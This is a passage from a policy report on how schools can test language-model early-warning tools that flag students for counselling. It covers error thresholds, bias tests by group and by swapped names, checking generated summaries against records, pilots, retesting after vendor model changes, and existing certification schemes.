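| Is an unjustified racial gap in outcomes unlawful if nobody intended it? | Yes | Yes | No longer under the Education Department's Title VI rules |
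| Can the family sue over misuse of the record? | Yes | Yes | Not under FERPA |

European law clearly protects students better than American law does against decisions such as exclusion from a course, but the difference is smaller when a model only describes a student. If the model labels a student "disengaged" and the only result is that teachers expect less, there may be no decision for Article 22 of the GDPR to restrict, and the AI Act probably does not treat the software as high-risk. The student can still ask to see the description and dispute it, but must first learn that it exists. The GDPR requires schools to tell students how they use their data, but most schools do this through a general privacy notice that a 14-year-old is unlikely to read.

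## How schools can test these systems before and after adoption

A school has to test an early-warning tool for a particular use, because an error that hardly matters in one use may be serious in another. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, a language model reads the records every weekend, and on Monday two counsellors get a list of students who may need support, with a generated summary about each. Testing this weekly list takes ten steps, and a single school can't do all of them well because it has too few students in serious trouble.

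| Step | Can one school do it alone? |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and the help available | Yes |
| 2. Compare the list with a simple rule | Only roughly |
| 3. Check accuracy on past local records | Only roughly |
| 4. Set the threshold by staff time and the cost of each error | Yes, but with rough accuracy figures |
| 5. Compare errors by group | Only large gaps in false alarms |
| 6. Run identity-swap tests | Yes |
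| 7. Check summaries line by line against the records | Yes |
| 8. Plant errors and see whether staff catch them | Yes |
| 9. Pilot the list with a comparison group | No |
| 10. Log corrections, complaints and outcomes, and fix in advance what would stop the use | Yes |

### Decide what the list is for

Before looking at products, the school should write down what a counsellor will do when the system flags a student. In this example, the counsellor talks to the student and can offer tutoring, a call home or a referral to a health service. The school's two counsellors have time for 20 such conversations a week. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no guidelines on how to act on its dropout scores and did not systematically record how schools responded, so it could not tell which responses worked.

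The school also needs a definition of "needed support" that somebody can check later. Bellwether (2026), an American education non-profit, advises states to agree on measures of success before they ask vendors for proposals. Otherwise a vendor can choose the measure on which its product does best. Suppose the school counts any student who, by the end of the next term, stopped attending, failed two courses or needed an urgent referral, and that 20 students met this definition last year. The definition leaves out students who were unhappy but coped. The school cannot identify them from old records, but it could use a questionnaire during the pilot.

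### Test it on last year's records

The school can run the tool on last year's records as they stood on one date, say 1 November, and see which of the 20 students it lists. The school has to remove everything staff added after that date, because a note from March that mentions "the hospital stay in January" would show the tool what happened later.

The cheapest alternative to the tool is a simple rule of the kind *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes. Here, the rule lists the students with the lowest attendance. The comparison is fair only if both lists are the same length, because a longer list finds more students whatever its quality. Suppose the tool's 40 names include 12 of the 20 students the school is trying to find, and the attendance list's 40 names include 10. Eight of those students are on both lists, so the tool alone found four and the rule alone found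 two. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 69% of the time, so the result gives no reason to prefer the tool.

If results from many schools also showed no difference, the school could select students by attendance and use the language model only to summarise their records. Counsellors would then know why each student was on the list.

A system's predictions can be mostly correct even if it misses most of the pupils it is meant to find. Addario and colleagues tested their index on 1.09 million former pupils in England, of whom 12% later spent a year not in education, employment or training (NEET). When the researchers counted a risk above 50% as a prediction that a pupil would become NEET, 89% of the predictions were correct. Predicting that no pupil would become NEET would have been correct for 88%. The index flagged only 25% of the pupils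 who became NEET, though 64% of the pupils it flagged did become NEET. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers tested the index on the same pupils they had used to build it. They recommend testing it on a later cohort.

The index was also less accurate for younger pupils. Its AUC passed 0.80 only in Year 10, when pupils are 14 or 15. A school that wants a list for 11-year-olds should therefore not rely on accuracy figures for 16-year-olds.

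### Choose the length of the list

Past records also show what the school gains by listing more students.

| Names on the list | Students found, out of 20 | Sensitivity | Precision | Time to see everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 40% | 1 week |
| 40 | 12 | 60% | 30% | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 16 | 80% | 16% | 5 weeks |

A vendor could advertise 80% sensitivity for this tool, but to reach that figure the tool would have to flag so many students that the counsellors would need five weeks to work through the list, and some of the students would get worse in that time.

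The cost of each kind of error also matters. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed case, a student belongs on the list when

risk > F / (F + M)

If the school considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should list students whose risk is above 10%. A percentage that a language model generates may not be calibrated, so the school should use the results from past records instead. Extending the list from 20 names to 40 finds four more cases among the 20 added names, a risk of 20%. Extending it from 40 to 100 finds another four among 60, a risk of about 7%. The school should therefore list 40 students. If it considers a missed case 20 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 5%. That justifies a list of 100, but the school would need to hire more counsellors.

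Addario and colleagues warn against treating any cut-off as decisive. A 30% risk of becoming NEET is well above the 12% base rate, and a low score does not justify refusing help to a pupil a teacher is worried about.

### Compare groups and swap names

A list of 40 students contains 12 correct flags and 28 false alarms, and misses eight students who needed support. Suppose four of the 20 students who needed support speak English as a second language, and the tool flagged three of them. Its sensitivity for this group is 75%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

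The school can learn more from false alarms, because 980 of its students did not have the outcome. If the tool wrongly flagged 12 of the 196 who speak English as a second language and 16 of the other 784, the false alarm rates would be 6% and 2%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

An identity-swap test works regardless of how many students were in trouble. The school, or preferably the district, can write several hundred invented student records, run each under two names, and compare whether the tool lists the student and what its summary recommends. The other students' records should stay the same in both runs, because the tool ranks students against each other.

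The school also needs enough records to detect a difference between names. If half the summaries under one name recommend tutoring and 40% do so under the other, the school would need about 390 separate records under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if it ran the same records under both names. By this measure, the test of behaviour plans that Chalkbeat reported could detect only large differences, because it used 50 runs for each set of names.

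### Check the text and the people who read it

To check a summary, a reader should split it into single claims and look each one up in the record. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) found that automatic checking also worked better one sentence at a time than on a whole paragraph. Suppose the tool writes this plausible-sounding sentence about the student in the example record: "Attendance has dropped to 88% since the house move, and staff describe the student as withdrawn." The 88% figure is correct, but the record contains no earlier figure to show that attendance dropped. The record links the house move to the student's mood, not to attendance, and only one member of staff described the student as withdrawn.

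To catch omissions, the reader should go through the record and note what a counsellor would need to know, before seeing the summary. Software can check the figures, as Pan and colleagues did in their audit, but a second language model is a poor substitute for a human reader. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two models checked the same 1,000 summaries for invented content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 25.5% of them and GPT-5.2 flagged none. A blind human check found that GPT-5.2 gave high marks even to summaries with small factual errors.

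A tool can make serious mistakes even if a test sample contains none. If 100 summaries contain no invented facts, up to 3% of all its summaries could still contain one. At 40 students a week, the tool would write 1,440 summaries in a 36-week school year, and up to about 43 of them could contain an invented fact.

The school then has to find out whether its staff would notice the system's errors. It can give counsellors summaries about invented students, with 40 errors planted among correct statements, and count how many they catch. The planted errors should include all four kinds: invented facts, omissions, reversed directions and unsupported causes. The school should also measure how often staff change a statement that was right. Using invented students avoids the risk that a planted error ends up in a real child's file.

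If staff caught 24 of the 40 errors, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that staff miss many errors. At that rate, if 5% of the year's 1,440 summaries contained a serious error, staff would miss about 29 of them. Counsellors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so they could miss more in practice. No published study appears to have run this test on summaries of student records, although most safeguards depend on staff catching errors.

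### Pilot the list and decide when to stop

Good accuracy on past records does not show that a system will help students. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, a study of this problem in medicine, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) concluded that without data on interventions, accuracy figures depend on strong assumptions, give only a best-case estimate of benefit, or do not meaningfully estimate it at all.

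Stanford HAI's *Language Models in the Classroom* (2025), a set of reflections by a university class on educational technology, recommends testing AI on students in phases, as in clinical trials. For the first term, the tool could generate the weekly list without showing it to counsellors. One trained person outside the trial would still have to read it for signs of immediate danger. Then some schools would get the tool's list and others would get a list of the same length based on attendance, with the same counsellor time. If the comparison schools got nothing, the pilot would mostly measure the benefit of extra conversations.

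Such a pilot would need about 1,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in chronic absence from 14% to 10%, the difference in the Midwestern trial. That figure assumes the pilot assigns students individually, and it would be considerably higher if the pilot assigned whole schools.

Once the list is in use, the school should log every correction staff make, every complaint, what help each student got and what happened afterwards. Before the start, it should also decide which findings would suspend or end the list's use, because staff who rely on a tool will find reasons to keep it. For example, the school could suspend the list at once if a summary with an invented claim of self-harm or abuse reached a student's file. It could also suspend the list if staff caught fewer than two-thirds of the planted errors or if changing a student's name altered who was listed.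 If the tool did no better than the attendance list across the whole pilot, the school would cancel the contract.

### Why one school is too small

Suppose the school tests the list of 100 names, which finds 16 of 20 students. Its sensitivity is 80%, but a different year's 20 students could easily have given 70% or 90%. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* students, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

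[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a tool finds 16 of the 20 students it should flag, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The tool could be missing anywhere from fewer than one in ten such students to about two in five. If 20 such schools pooled their results and the tool found 320 of 400 students, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 84%.

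Comparing groups requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% sensitivity in one group and 70% in another, researchers would need about 290 students with the outcome in each group. If 2% of students have the outcome, each group would need about 14,500 students in total. A large city or a state could run this comparison, but most districts are too small.

Pooling results across schools works only if the schools define the outcome in the same way and use the same version of the tool. Pooling is safer for routine data than for staff notes. In Addario's study, differences between English local authorities accounted for less than 2% of the unexplained variation in which pupils ended up not in education, employment or training (NEET), once the model included pupils' own circumstances. That suggests the same facts carry a similar risk in most places, though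 it doesn't show that the index is equally accurate everywhere. Staff notes vary much more, because staff at one school may write a paragraph about every upset child while those at another write nothing. Each school should therefore see its own results next to the pooled ones, because the average can hide a tool's failure at a single school.

### When the vendor changes the model

These results apply to only one version of the product. If the supplier replaces the language model or rewrites its instructions, the tool may list different students and describe them differently. Under *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards that England's Department for Education last updated on 19 January, suppliers should test new versions and models before release. A supplier cannot test them on a school's records without access to those records, so the school has to repeat some of the tests.

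Retesting after a change takes little work if the school keeps a fixed test set: last year's records, the invented records used for identity swaps, and a sample of summaries that people have already checked. After each change, staff rerun the set and compare the new list of flagged students with the old one. Even if the new model is better on average, it may flag 70 students where the old one flagged 40, so the school may need to reset the threshold. The vendor should not see the test set, because it could then adjust the product to do well on those records. The contract must also require the vendor to announce changes, since the school might not otherwise know to retest.

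### When help makes a good list look bad

Accuracy figures become harder to interpret once counsellors act on the list. As in Wisconsin, a correct flag can look like a false alarm because the help worked. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes this paradox in general terms. The table shows how large the effect could be for the list of 40, which includes 12 of the 20 students who would have the outcome without help.

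| What happens after the flags | Flagged students with the outcome | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do nothing | 12 of 40 | 30% | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Help prevents half of the flagged cases | 6 of 40 | 15% | 6 / 14 = 43% |
| Help prevents all of the flagged cases | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0 / 8 = 0% |
| Lower expectations cause four more cases | 16 of 40 | 40% | 16 / 24 = 67% |

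If support helps every flagged student avoid the predicted problem, every flag counts as a false alarm. A harmful label also distorts the results, because it makes the tool look more accurate by helping to cause the problem it predicted. The Department for Education reports that Huntcliff School in England, which combines a risk tool with staff knowledge and careers support, had no or almost no pupils become NEET (not in education, employment or training) for four years in a row. Nearly every flag there would count as a false alarm. The support may have worked, or few of the pupils may have been at risk in the first place, and it is impossible to tell which from the outcomes alone.

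The distortion can also make the next version of a system worse. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) warns that retraining a model on outcomes its own predictions have influenced can introduce bias. If students with 88% attendance do well because counsellors help them, a retrained model may rate 88% attendance as low risk and stop flagging those students, who would then lose that help. A school that adjusts a language model's instructions to fit last year's outcomes could make the same mistake.

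Results from the silent term don't have this problem, because counsellors have not yet acted on the flags. After that term, the school needs some students whose help did not depend on the list. If 60 students are close to the threshold and counsellors can see only 30, choosing the 30 by lottery would be fair and would provide a comparison group. Kim and Perdomo's method for learning good decision rules also needs data in which chance determined the decisions.

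### What existing schemes test

Four schemes could save schools some of this work. The only official one is the Department for Education's standards, which are guidance for suppliers in England. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (June 2026) proposes rules for American states. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains how the organisation rates AI products used by children and schools. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* sets out a certification that American companies can apply for.

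| Scheme | Does it cover a list that only staff see? | What it requires | What it omits for this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | In part | Testing with realistic users and uses, retesting of new versions, a risk assessment and a complaints process | Error rates, and a check of summaries against records |
| Federation of American Scientists | Yes, if the tool monitors behaviour or mental health | Error rates, results by group, a public assessment before purchase, yearly reports, and renewal after three years | A check of summaries against records, and a comparison with a simple rule |
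| Common Sense Media | Sometimes | Repeated tests by people, ratings on eight principles, and 95% detection of clear crisis disclosures | Tests on real school records, and a limit on false alarms |
| Digital Promise | Yes, if the company applies | Documents on privacy, security and bias, labels on AI content, and a way to override at least one AI decision | Any test of accuracy |

The English standards focus on chatbots that students use. Their sections on filtering, monitoring and mental health apply only to these chatbots, while a list generated for staff falls under the more general sections on testing, privacy and governance. Under the standards, student chatbots should also detect distress from signs such as "night-time usage spikes" and produce reports on every learner that flag concerning cases. This would add to the generated judgements about students, but the standards don't specify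 how accurate those judgements should be. Late-night use is weak evidence of distress, so a chatbot that flagged every student who used it late at night could meet this expectation even if most of its flags were false alarms.

Suppliers can also declare for themselves that they meet the DfE's safety standards. Urquhart does this for Oak, which makes an AI lesson assistant, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. The University of Oxford, in its *Call for Submissions*, asks for imagined examples to help explain what the standards mean in practice. A school should ask a supplier for its test results, not just a statement that it complies.

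The American memo comes closest to the ten steps. It would make districts record who validated a product and whether they stood to gain from the sale, and an assurance such as "tested for bias" would not be enough. After a serious failure, the district would suspend the system if necessary and tell affected families within a set period, such as 48 to 72 hours. States would pay for shared expertise and independent evaluations, which could provide the pooled data that single schools lack. The memo is only a proposal, however, and its error rates cover predictions and alerts, so they could miss mistakes in how a tool describes the 40 students it correctly chose. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model law for states, would not cover the weekly list because it applies only to tools that interact directly with students.

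Common Sense Media has the most practical experience. Its researchers pose as teenagers, run the same prompt several times and publish a rating even if the company does not cooperate. The method is designed for products that young people use, but the organisation has also tested text about students in its work on behaviour plans. Its 95% threshold for detecting crisis disclosures is demanding. To be 95% confident that a product meets it, testers would need the product to recognise 59 disclosures without missing one. The threshold does not account for false alarms, so a product that treated every message as a crisis would pass. It also covers only clear disclosures, whereas a school's records mostly contain hints such as "seems withdrawn".

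Companies that make the models help fund the institute. KEYT reported that it would start with $20 million a year from backers including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, who have no say in its research. Panorama's assistant for school staff runs on Anthropic's model, so a school reading the institute's rating of such a product should know about this funding.

To certify a product, Digital Promise asks the vendor for evidence of good practice, such as two examples of bias that the vendor found and reduced. These examples show that the vendor looked for bias, but not how much remains. A certificate lasts two years, during which the vendor may change its language model several times. Digital Promise states on its page *Responsibly Designed AI Certified Products* that certification is not an endorsement of a product or its efficacy, and that it should help educators decide which products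 to pilot.

Some districts have responded to the lack of testing by restricting AI. According to The Hechinger Report, New York City banned generative AI for a year for students up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles blocked all students from using it on district devices. These bans apply to students' own use of AI, so a system that gives counsellors a list of students could continue to operate under either one.

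### Less data, local models and human review

Schools can also limit the harm from errors that testing misses, for example by giving the tool less data. Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* advises districts to let vendors collect only the minimum needed for the service. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) suggests that an inexpensive subset of the data could predict dropout about as well as richer sources, at least well enough to decide which college students need a closer look. A school can test this by removing one kind of data at a time, such as chats or staff notes, and checking whether the tool finds fewer of last year's 20 students.

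Leaving out data can remove the explanation for a student's record. Without the medical note, a girl who was absent because of illness looks the same as a truant. Language models also showed more bias when they had only vague information about a student. If the school removes ethnicity from the tool's data, it still needs that information in a separate file to compare errors by group.

Schools can also run the language model on their own computers. According to Stanford HAI's class, local models give more control over private data but may take more engineering work. Running the model locally also helps with testing, because the model stays the same until the school changes it. The main drawback is that models small enough for a school's computers tend to make more mistakes, as Ministral 14B did when Van den Bulck's team had it explain predictions about students. Newer small models may do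 better, but the school would have to check. Keeping the data in the building also does not stop teachers from reading summaries they have no reason to see.

Human review is the safeguard that rules most often require. Pennsylvania recommends it for high-stakes uses such as placement and discipline, and Oklahoma law requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom. If a counsellor spends ten minutes checking each summary against the file, 40 summaries a week take nearly seven hours that the counsellor cannot spend with students. Software that checks the figures and shows the source beside each claim would shorten the review, but a busy counsellor may still only skim, as some social workers did.

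Review also cannot reveal a pattern spread across many students, such as the differences by student name in Common Sense Media's behaviour plans, so even a school that checks every summary carefully still needs the identity-swap test.
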